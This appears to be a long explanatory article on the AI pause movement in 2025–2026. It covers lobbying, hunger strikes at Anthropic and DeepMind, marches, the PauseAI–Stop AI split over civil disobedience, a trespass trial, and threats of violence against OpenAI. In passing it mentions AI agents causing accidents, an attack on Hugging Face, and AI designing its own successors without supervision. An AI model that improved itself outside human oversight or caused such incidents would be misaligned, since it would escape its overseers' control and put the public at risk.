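Politicians cooperate with the professional campaigners. ControlAI has briefed the British prime minister's office, and its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where MIRI's chief executive and the Future of Life Institute's leaders testified. No protest group has reported getting anywhere near 125 legislators to sign a statement. But the protest groups that lobby have much less money for it, and nobody has made a fair comparison, for example by sending PauseAI's volunteers and ControlAI's staff to similar offices with the same request.

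Ministers have been harder to reach. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, who can raise an issue but do not decide government policy.

Some AI company employees have supported a ban under their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". They are two people out of thousands and their employers have not joined them, but both were willing to be quoted alongside a proposal for prison sentences of up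 to 20 years.

ControlAI is polite with politicians, but its relations with established safety organisations are worse. Its leaders' allies at Conjecture had accused many safety specialists of lying. Transformer pointed out that ControlAI's published plan devotes over 500 words to criticising Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work. A think tank that depends on Open Philanthropy's grants has an obvious reason to be wary, whether or not ControlAI holds demonstrations.

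Insiders do care how advocates make their case, however. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It soon parted with him after people found that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

Protesters seem comfortable with the professionals. PauseAI's newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* called an article by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti "brilliant". Kokotajlo has endorsed ControlAI's Canadian campaign, and on 19 November he joined Coxon at the rally outside Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who had spent years trying to judge Anthropic on its merits, also went. He thought the company's strategy might conceivably work, but that its staff should now spend their time arguing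 for laws that would stop it.

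## Why do protesters target companies that stress safety?

On 19 November 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic, whose chief executive had spent the autumn arguing that the industry should slow down. They did not choose Meta, although Mark Zuckerberg had implied that no slowdown was needed. Campaigners have also marched to the offices of Meta and xAI, but the hunger strikes of 2025 and 2026 took place at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

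### What a careful company offers a protester

Protesters at Anthropic can quote the company's own statements about the danger of AI. Guido Reichstadter, who fasted outside its office in 2025, complained in The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* that "their CEO acknowledges" that the technology puts Reichstadter's life at risk. Anthropic has since made more such statements. It wrote on its website that AI able to build its own successor could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) noted. In its share prospectus, it acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would not be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

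If the manager of a chemical plant told the neighbours there was a one in four chance of a disaster, they would probably protest there before they went to a rival plant whose manager said nothing could go wrong, even if the rival plant were more dangerous. The first manager might then learn to say less. Anthropic now has shareholders and must tell them what could go wrong, but a company that is still private has more freedom to keep quiet, and seeing candid companies draw protests gives it a reason to.

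Protesters also think the staff may listen. Reichstadter told a fellow hunger striker the story of Sodom, in which God agrees to spare the city if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. In September 2026, marchers called on employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for internationally agreed limits, Africanews reported. This appeal makes most sense at a company where many people already fear extinction from AI, because employees who dismiss the risk will ignore it. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the risk above 10% and already accepts most of the protesters' argument.

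David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who runs the nonprofit Evitable, spoke at the November rally but doubted that it would sway many employees. He thought some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". An incrementalist would worry that protests will sway employees, because the people most likely to quit after talking to a hunger striker are the ones most worried about safety, and if they leave, the company goes on with fewer of them. Buck Shlegeris's plan for a careless company relied on about ten such people staying. Protesters can reply that Jacob Coxon got more attention from politicians by leaving than he would have by staying, though a tenth resignation would probably attract much less attention than the first.

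Some campaigners think Anthropic's reputation for safety is itself harmful. A senator who hears that the most safety-minded company is building stronger models may assume the risks are being handled responsibly. A graduate who would never work for a reckless lab may join a careful one and help it move faster. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that prominent figures in AI responded with a statement accusing the company of being disingenuous about safety. But Anthropic's reputation also makes its warnings more believable than the protesters' own, so protesters quote them.

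Protesters also have a simpler reason to target Anthropic. Coxon said at the rally that it was one of the few organisations that might achieve RSI by 2027, so anyone who fears RSI would protest there even if its executives were polite.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's main argument, which it gave when it withdrew its promise to pause, is that if a careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace. A company at the frontier can also set an example. OpenAI adopted a scaling policy after Anthropic did and matched its offer to let in outside evaluators, and it would have had little reason to copy a company that had stopped competing. Tom's Hardware argues that if one country's labs stopped using AI to improve AI, others would continue, perhaps in a country with a poor human rights record.

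If Anthropic were four months ahead of OpenAI and stopped training tomorrow, OpenAI would reach the same capabilities four months later than Anthropic would have, or sooner if it hired Anthropic's researchers. The world would gain at most four months, and governments would lose the developer most willing to admit evaluators.

That calculation leaves out how a halt would affect everyone else. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars gave up its business because it thought the product too dangerous, few governments could ignore it. Protesters who demand a unilateral halt are in effect counting on this reaction. Nobody has tried it, and the companies have a large financial interest in believing that it would not work.

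Many protesters agree with the companies that a developer that slowed down alone would be overtaken. A former software engineer at a march on 14 November told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and if only the United States did, China would. He concluded that only a treaty could help. Elliot Callender, who began a fast at Anthropic that month, wanted the company to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Amodei advocates slower development, but does far less than Callender demanded, and a company that spent 80% of its revenue on lobbying could not keep paying for the computers it needs.

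A conditional promise is harder for a company to refuse on these grounds, because it binds the company only if every rival makes the same promise. The companies could say that nobody has defined what stopping means or how they would check on each other, and that competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Those are reasons to negotiate the wording, but they don't explain why the companies haven't publicly answered the people who asked.

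### The fasts of September 2025

Reichstadter had protested for other causes before he turned to AI. In April 2022 he fasted for 14 days to make the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as Morgan recounts. On 1 September 2025, aged 45, he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting.

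Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk people's lives, and said he would continue his fast until Amodei agreed to meet him. Anthropic had not publicly responded after two weeks. Reichstadter took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and ended his fast after 30 days. He wrote that people with everything at stake could not stand by while "corrupt and inept governments" protected the companies.

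A few days after Reichstadter started, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for a request that would make the world better and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might agree to within weeks. Trazzi later wrote that a close colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis and that "we can assume he's now read it". Hassabis did not reply publicly.

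Trazzi fainted and stopped on 11 September, on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued without him but also finished before Reichstadter did.

Other people in AI safety disagreed about whether the fasts were wise. One objection was that a hunger strike is a bad choice for anyone who doesn't want the public to see its target as a villain. A defender answered that every protest implies its target is doing something wrong. That is true, but a hunger striker makes a stronger accusation than someone holding a placard, because the striker also invites the public to blame the company for their suffering. This is hard to reconcile with seeing the company's staff as potential allies. Reichstadter, who was demanding that Amodei justify himself, had less reason to care about this than Trazzi, who wanted Hassabis to agree to something.

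Critics also feared that attention would encourage others to risk their health. The fear was reasonable, since within days of Reichstadter's announcement two men in London had followed him and one had fainted.

### Elliot Callender

Callender, who is 22, started his fast at Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares began trading. He listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

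Anthropic could meet one of the conditions without giving up its business. It would have to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product. The warning would explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. It would also say how long researchers had discussed extinction and describe the attack on Hugging Face. Three other conditions are much more demanding: that Anthropic halt all AI development and spend the 80% on lobbying, that governments ratify a treaty ending AI development, or that California or the federal government use executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.

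The last four conditions do not require anyone to concede anything. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition, or if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. He would also stop if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set in advance. His fast is therefore less of an ultimatum than Reichstadter's was.

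On the second day, Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him at a table of empty plates. Callender said that it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days. Fasting that long would be dangerous. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved to death in 1981 did so after 46 to 73 days.

Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. If Anthropic adds the warning, he plans to make the same demand of OpenAI.

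The warning label is a more modest demand than the fast suggests. Anthropic has already told investors about existential risks, and Callender wants it to tell its customers too. If only Anthropic added a label, some customers might switch to a rival without one. A law requiring every developer to use the same label would remove that problem, and incrementalists could draft it.

### Marches, and who counted the marchers

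PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025 drew a few dozen people. Eight months later the group marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. One of Pull the Plug's founders also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while illustrators objected to AI companies copying their work and many other marchers mentioned the water that data centres use.

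Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi started, organized most of the San Francisco marches. In March 2026 nearly 200 people, including Reichstadter, marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which may have been true, though the London march had been bigger. On 11 July the group marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) reports "hundreds" of protesters in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, which fits the figure of about 400 for that day.

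The September march went from OpenAI to Anthropic's offices. Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city, was taking place next door, with Altman and Amodei among its speakers. Outside, dozens of protesters chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement.

The October protest was part of a national walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised the walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race and Evitable as partners for the day, along with National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that the protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about data centres and water. On 14 November Stop the AI Race returned to OpenAI to demand a treaty before Presidents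 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AFP's report, published in Greek as enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, mentioned plans for rallies in about 20 cities.

| Date | Place | Size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | London, DeepMind | A few dozen | Transformer |
| Late February 2026 | London, four offices | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer, as an estimate; Pull the Plug for the 500 |
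| A weekend in March 2026 | San Francisco, from Anthropic | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco, from OpenAI | Hundreds | Hunter |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco, from OpenAI | Dozens | Africanews |
| Tuesday 20 October | San Francisco, OpenAI | About two dozen | KQED |
| Saturday 14 November | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 150 | AFP |

Attendance did not rise steadily. The July march took place on the first day of the attack on Hugging Face, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of it, and the marches after that summer of alarming news were smaller. This was partly because of the day of the week. In San Francisco, the three weekend marches each drew about 150 people or more, while the September and October protests fell on working days. The October walkout also spread its supporters over many cities.

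The crowd counts are rough, and most come from reporters rather than organisers, who have a reason to count generously. Not every marcher is a pause advocate, since someone holding a sign about water may only want a limit on data centres. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November march, did not mind the small turnout. She said people might hear the movement as a whisper, but enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

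### 19 November 2026

Earlier that week, on Tuesday 17 November, Stop AI members had stood outside Anthropic and sung that the AI race was marching on, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

Thursday's events began with the lawful rally against RSI. Coxon told reporters there that it didn't matter whether people invested in Anthropic, because "we have to stop RSI". He wanted the company to lobby governments and work with its rivals towards a complete ban. Kokotajlo said autonomous AI development was the kind of thing a comic-book villain would attempt. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried that a listed company would be under more pressure to keep its lead. One chant, according to Africanews' *US* (2026), was "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Taken literally, the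 protesters chanting this were asking for slower development, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a ban.

At noon, Stop AI blocked the entrance to the offices with a sit-in. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reported that police arrested four people at the building owner's request and cited them. KQED reported "around four" arrests. Stop AI had blocked office doors before. The rally's organisers had not asked anyone to break the law.

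KQED counted over 100 protesters, and AFP's report in Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred, in the rain. The Guardian reported about three dozen people from two groups by 11:00, a figure repeated in UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. These figures are compatible if most of the crowd came later in the day. Only the Guardian's figure has a time attached, so it suggests a slow start to the morning but is a poor measure of the whole protest.

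A separate protest, easily confused with this one, took place in New York on the same day. According to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), about 30 people gathered at the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police arrested at least four who rushed to block its front door. The organizer, Stop Funding Billionaires, mainly worried that ordinary people's pensions would be invested in an AI bubble. Protesters there also objected to the military's use of Anthropic's AI.

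Arrests affected how some outlets presented the day. KQED put San Francisco's four arrests in its headline, although more than 100 people, including Coxon, had attended. AFP instead led with a protester's words about not wanting to die. Someone who read only KQED's headline would learn about the arrests but not that former lab researchers wanted a ban on RSI.

### What the protests achieved

The fasts brought press coverage. Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism covered the strikes of 2025, and Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about his. Gizmodo, Tom's Hardware and Mission Local covered Callender's fast within ten days. Some of this coverage is thin. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a third-hand Ukrainian report, almost reversed Callender's remark that a fast of more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic.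 It said he wanted to avoid such a long fast to spare the company bad publicity.

Callender also says that he spoke with several people from Anthropic and that they were sympathetic, and Trazzi says his fast had support inside DeepMind. These are the strikers' own impressions. An employee has good reason to be kind to a hungry man outside the office whatever she thinks of his demands, so her sympathy is weak evidence of what she will do at work.

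No protest is known to have led to a public resignation. Coxon left Anthropic nine days before marchers called on staff to quit, and he joined the protesters afterwards. His resignation probably helped the November rally more than earlier rallies influenced his decision to resign.

The companies have not met any of the strikers' main demands. Amodei did not publicly answer Reichstadter's letter. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause five months after Reichstadter's fast ended, the opposite of what he had asked for. The companies' pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed accidents with their own agents. Protesters had warned about self-improving AI for months before Amodei called for slower development that September, but so had researchers inside his company, and there is no evidence that he listened to the protesters.

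The protests' effect on other activists is easier to trace. Reichstadter's hunger strike inspired Trazzi's. Trazzi asked DeepMind for a conditional halt, which became the main demand of the group he went on to lead. That group has since held most of San Francisco's marches. Callender had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before he began his hunger strike.

Former employees could help settle whether protests also change minds inside the companies. Those who left an AI lab over safety could say whether protesters influenced their decision. Coxon has already given many interviews, so a reporter could ask him.

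## Why did PauseAI and Stop AI split over breaking the law?

Stop AI, which held the sit-in at Anthropic's doors on 19 November 2026, formed because PauseAI would not let its members break the law. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and agreed with it about the danger, but thought lawful protest would never be enough to stop the companies.

### PauseAI's rule

Morgan reported that PauseAI's code of conduct bans violence and also requires members to obey the law. The second requirement led to the split because it rules out civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open and nonviolent lawbreaking as a form of protest. A ban on violence alone would allow members to sit in a doorway until the police carried them away.

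One reason for the rule is democratic. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that her group's April 2026 trip to Congress was "democratic change through democratic means." She has argued since 2023 that most people already want to stop AI. If she is right, campaigners mainly need to turn that opinion into pressure on politicians, which they can do legally.

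The other reason is reputation. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messaging tightly so that nobody associates it with extreme views. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the original group, has said protests are a small part of its work and most of its results came from volunteers who quietly emailed and met politicians. A legislator's office might hesitate to meet those volunteers if their colleagues were awaiting trial.

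PauseAI also wants to appeal to people who like technology. When Transformer described the protest groups as "anti-AI", a PauseAI supporter objected that many members consider themselves techno-optimists and that some work in AI development. Chaining office doors shut would make such people harder to recruit.

### Two accounts of 2024

Elmore told Goldman that Kirchner and Reichstadter pushed for civil disobedience, which PauseAI's rules forbade, and that she "kicked them out."

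Morgan, who went hiking with Reichstadter and heard about his past, does not mention an expulsion. She says the men bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI did not allow, and that this led them to start a new group.

Both accounts can be true, since Elmore could have expelled them for wanting to break the law and they could have started Stop AI for the same reason. Elmore was speaking days after an attack on Sam Altman's home, when reporters were asking whether her group was involved, so she had good reason to stress how firmly she had dealt with people who wanted to break the law. An activist looking for recruits would rather talk about starting a new group than about being expelled from an old one.

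Despite the split, Stop AI's members joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, where Elmore gave a speech. The march was legal, so it did not break PauseAI's rule.

### The case for blockades

Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. Morgan compares the group's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruptive protests.

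*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an essay on the EA Forum, explains why a movement might escalate. Researchers warn about a technology and call for accountability. If powerful groups profit from it, the warnings are dismissed. Campaigners then hold demonstrations, and when those fail too, some of them turn to direct action, such as strikes, sit-ins and blockades at the places they hold responsible.

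Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 letter from Birmingham jail is the best-known account of how direct action is supposed to work. He argued that it creates enough tension to make a community face an issue it has refused to negotiate. By this reasoning, a blockade can succeed without stopping the company if it makes other people decide what they think.

King also wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. Stop AI's members have mostly met that standard, since they announced their actions through a bullhorn and waited for the police. But the Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters were breaking the rule they wanted to end, while Stop AI doesn't object to trespass law. It breaks that law to protest against something else, so it has to explain why doing so is justified.

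Reichstadter argued that breaking the law was necessary. At OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, he said that people have a right "to take nonviolent direct action to stop an imminent threat to our lives". He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door.

### OpenAI's front door

That was the last in a series of blockades at OpenAI that began in October 2024. It took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Kirchner told the crowd that the company "should not exist" if it was trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone.

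OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and had already spent short periods in jail for protests about nuclear weapons and foreign conflicts. She met Stop AI's founders at a demonstration in support of Palestine.

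The three defendants readily admitted that they had stopped OpenAI from doing business. They wanted a trial because it would publicise their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time "a jury of normal people" was asked about extinction from AI.

In early November 2025, a member of their defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre during Sam Altman's talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. Reichstadter said the blockades were the reason Altman would have to answer for "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". The subpoena got national publicity but produced no testimony, because a judge quashed it in December at the request of Altman's lawyers.

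The trial was due to begin on Friday 5 December. The day before, Reichstadter went back to OpenAI, although a judge had barred him from the premises, and the police arrested him. He was still in jail without bond on Friday, and the court moved the trial to 29 January. Kirchner had missed a hearing in November, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest.

### The verdict

Kaufmyn was the first of the three to stand trial. Before the trial, she told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026) that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California, a defendant must normally show, among other things, that she faced an emergency, that she had no adequate lawful alternative, and that a reasonable person would have believed the act necessary.

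The two groups disagree about the second condition, that there was no adequate alternative. If PauseAI's petitions and meetings with legislators are an adequate alternative, the defence fails. Kaufmyn also had to show how a locked door could help prevent extinction, which is difficult because OpenAI trains its models in data centres and the building was closed that day. A blockade could help only by changing the minds of people who heard about it.

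Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, testified for her as an expert witness. The jury convicted her on all four counts: trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. David Krueger of Evitable said the jury had rejected the necessity defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. A jury can reject that defence without deciding that AI is safe, since it might think that chaining a door would not prevent the harm.

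Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of constitutional free speech concerns, Mishaan told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). That charge best described what the defendants had said they were doing.

Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she expected to serve seven, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August 2026, aged 69.

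Kaufmyn's supporters presented this as the first imprisonment over a protest against AI, and Krueger said Kaufmyn might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Reichstadter had spent time in jail the previous December, but he was awaiting trial, so Kaufmyn seems to have been the first person to serve a sentence. The outcome of his charges is unclear from reports of her trial.

### Who leads Stop AI

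The founders lost control of Stop AI before any of the defendants appeared in court. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan. If that date is right, he had already left when he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September, although reporters have often described it as a Stop AI protest.

That autumn the group elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as its leader. Hall thought that people shut down when they get too scared, and he wanted to talk about more than extinction. Kirchner objected to the softer message. In November he asked for access to the group's money and hit Hall when he was refused. He was out of the group within days and then disappeared.

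By February 2026, Kaufmyn sat on Stop AI's leadership council, and members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group. She told Morgan that Stop AI now talked about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as extinction, because the members didn't want the message "to be all doom". In April, Goldman described Valerie Sizemore as one of five co-leaders. PauseAI, the less radical group, has kept extinction at the centre of its message.

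Stop AI announced in April 2026 that it had removed both founders in 2025. But Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial opened, and Gazetteer SF called him the most radical and best-known activist "currently affiliated" with it. Police arrested him at Stop AI's sit-in on 19 November, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

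Neither Reichstadter nor Stop AI appears to have explained this publicly. He may have rejoined the group, or he may attend its protests without being a member or helping to run it. The second explanation fits what Morgan found in February, when Reichstadter was acting independently and recruiting people for the cause. The four people arrested will each have a court date, and prosecutors may then ask who organised the sit-in.

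The new leaders had planned to spend less time at company offices. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College. PauseAI would agree with her about legislators. But the sit-in at Anthropic three months after she went to jail suggests that Stop AI hasn't given up blockades.

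### The argument from urgency

At a press conference in November 2025, Kaufmyn said she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said, and asked her listeners what they would do.

She argues that there is a serious chance everyone will die soon, that lawful campaigning won't prevent this in time, and that blocking a door might help and hurts almost nobody. Someone who accepts all three claims has little reason to condemn a blockade and some reason to join one.

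Many AI safety professionals accept the first step and some accept the second, but hardly any block doorways in protest. In December 2026, Pho described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. To Stop AI, these advocates seem not to take their own beliefs seriously.

But high stakes aren't evidence that a blockade is a good idea, because they magnify its harms as much as its benefits. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton's 20% estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Suppose a halt would remove that risk for 8 billion people. A blockade that raised the chance of a halt by one in a million would save 1,600 lives on average, and one that lowered it by as much would lose 1,600. Someone who fears extinction therefore has a strong reason to care whether blockades help.

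### Would it work?

The hunger strikes of 2025 raised the same question. A critic commenting on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* argued that such protests almost always reach only people who already agree, and suspected they partly serve to show loyalty to other radicals. Another reader thought effective altruists were far too quick to call these tactics useless, given how little evidence they had.

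Stop AI has drawn little attention in San Francisco but more further afield. About 20 members attended the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. It judged that the group had struggled to gain traction despite growing public anger about data centres. But the subpoena made national news, and the Guardian and India's NDTV covered Kaufmyn's jailing. PauseAI's volunteers could not easily have got that coverage by writing to their representatives.

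Some effective altruists doubt that the climate movement's tactics will work for AI safety. Scientists broadly agree about climate change, and even clumsy climate policies usually cut some emissions. Experts disagree much more about the risk of extinction from AI, and a clumsy halt to AI development might make things worse. Climate protest was also familiar long before activists began blocking roads, whereas the first people to blockade an AI company may set the public's impression of everyone who worries about AI.

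Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that AI safety could learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics, in which some groups try to change how the public thinks while others push for specific changes. On that view, PauseAI and Stop AI helped the AI safety movement by separating. The benefit is smaller if outsiders can't tell them apart. After the attack on Altman's home, Goldman wrote a single article about both groups, partly because their names were so similar.

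### Who gave them the right?

PauseAI objects on democratic grounds that a few people with a padlock have no authority to decide whether a lawful business opens. Krueger answered at Kaufmyn's press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Nobody voted for the race to superintelligence either, which is a good reason to demand a vote but doesn't obviously entitle anyone to act without one.

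Stop AI can reply that it does leave the decision to others, since its members wait for the police, ask for a jury, and want governments to impose the ban. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety", but her office's own account of that Saturday describes no one in danger. Her office had a better point, which was that officers had offered to let the protest continue a few feet away. Stop AI would say that PauseAI already protests on the pavement, and that companies find such protests easy to ignore.

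A harder test is whether Stop AI's supporters would accept the same argument from people they disagree with. Protesters who block the doors of abortion clinics sincerely believe that they are saving lives the law has failed to protect. Reichstadter, who spent 28 hours on a bridge to defend abortion rights, would presumably not excuse them. He could answer that he is right about who will die and they are wrong, but then the defence depends on his own judgement, and the clinic protesters trust theirs too.

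### Who checks the judgement?

Suppose blockading a laboratory would do harm, and ten people considering it each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the chance that it happens is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The usual advice is to consult others who share the goal and give their doubts a lot of weight. PauseAI's rule does something similar by taking the decision away from individual members.

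The same reasoning counts against the AI companies. If several of them can each build superintelligence alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Their employees are therefore poorly placed to criticize Stop AI on these grounds.

People who are right about the danger can still be wrong about the remedy. A commenter under *Don't associate AI safety with activism* thought a pause would make matters worse by pushing researchers towards better algorithms. Deadlines can be wrong too. The earliest date in Kaufmyn's range passed in November 2026, and the latest is November 2028.

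But a mistake of this kind does little harm when the tactic is chaining a door. If Kaufmyn is wrong, the police had to cut a chain off the door of a closed office, and she lost a week. The chance of being wrong is a much stronger objection to actions that people can't undo, which can explain why someone might accept a blockade but rule out violence however high the stakes.

The argument from urgency doesn't itself rule out violence, so it needs a separate limit. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* pointed out that to a young man convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone, burning down a chief executive's house "might seem like the lesser of two evils". Sizemore thinks this risk makes Stop AI's work more important, because nonviolent organising gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

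## What did threats and attacks do to the pause movement?

Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Valerie Sizemore's group, disappeared in November 2025, on the day OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that callers attributed to him. The following April, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Nobody was hurt in either case, but critics began to ask whether talk of extinction drives people to violence. Kirchner had been missing for almost five months when Sizemore said that nonviolent organising gave frightened people something else to do.

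### The lockdown of November 2025

On Friday 21 November, OpenAI warned its San Francisco staff that an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", as Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Callers told police that Kirchner, 27, had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear the OpenAI logo.

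Kirchner was supposed to be at a press conference outside the courthouse that morning with the two other people on trial over Stop AI's blockades. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the invitation quoted him as saying they had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, because letting it build superintelligence amounted to allowing the murder of people he loved.

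Days before he vanished, Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during the dispute in which he allegedly hit Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders. Stop AI itself contacted the police and publicised his disappearance. A researcher who campaigns against the AI race also phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them about him.

The lockdown and the disappearance are undisputed, but the threat and a report that Kirchner may have tried to get weapons are allegations. No attack followed. He was still missing in July 2026, so his side of the story is unknown. People who knew him told The Atlantic that he had often declared his commitment to nonviolence and that they had believed him. They also said he was under great strain and often talked about AI killing his sister. His friends feared for his safety while police warned that he was armed, according to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist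 on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*.

### The attack of April 2026

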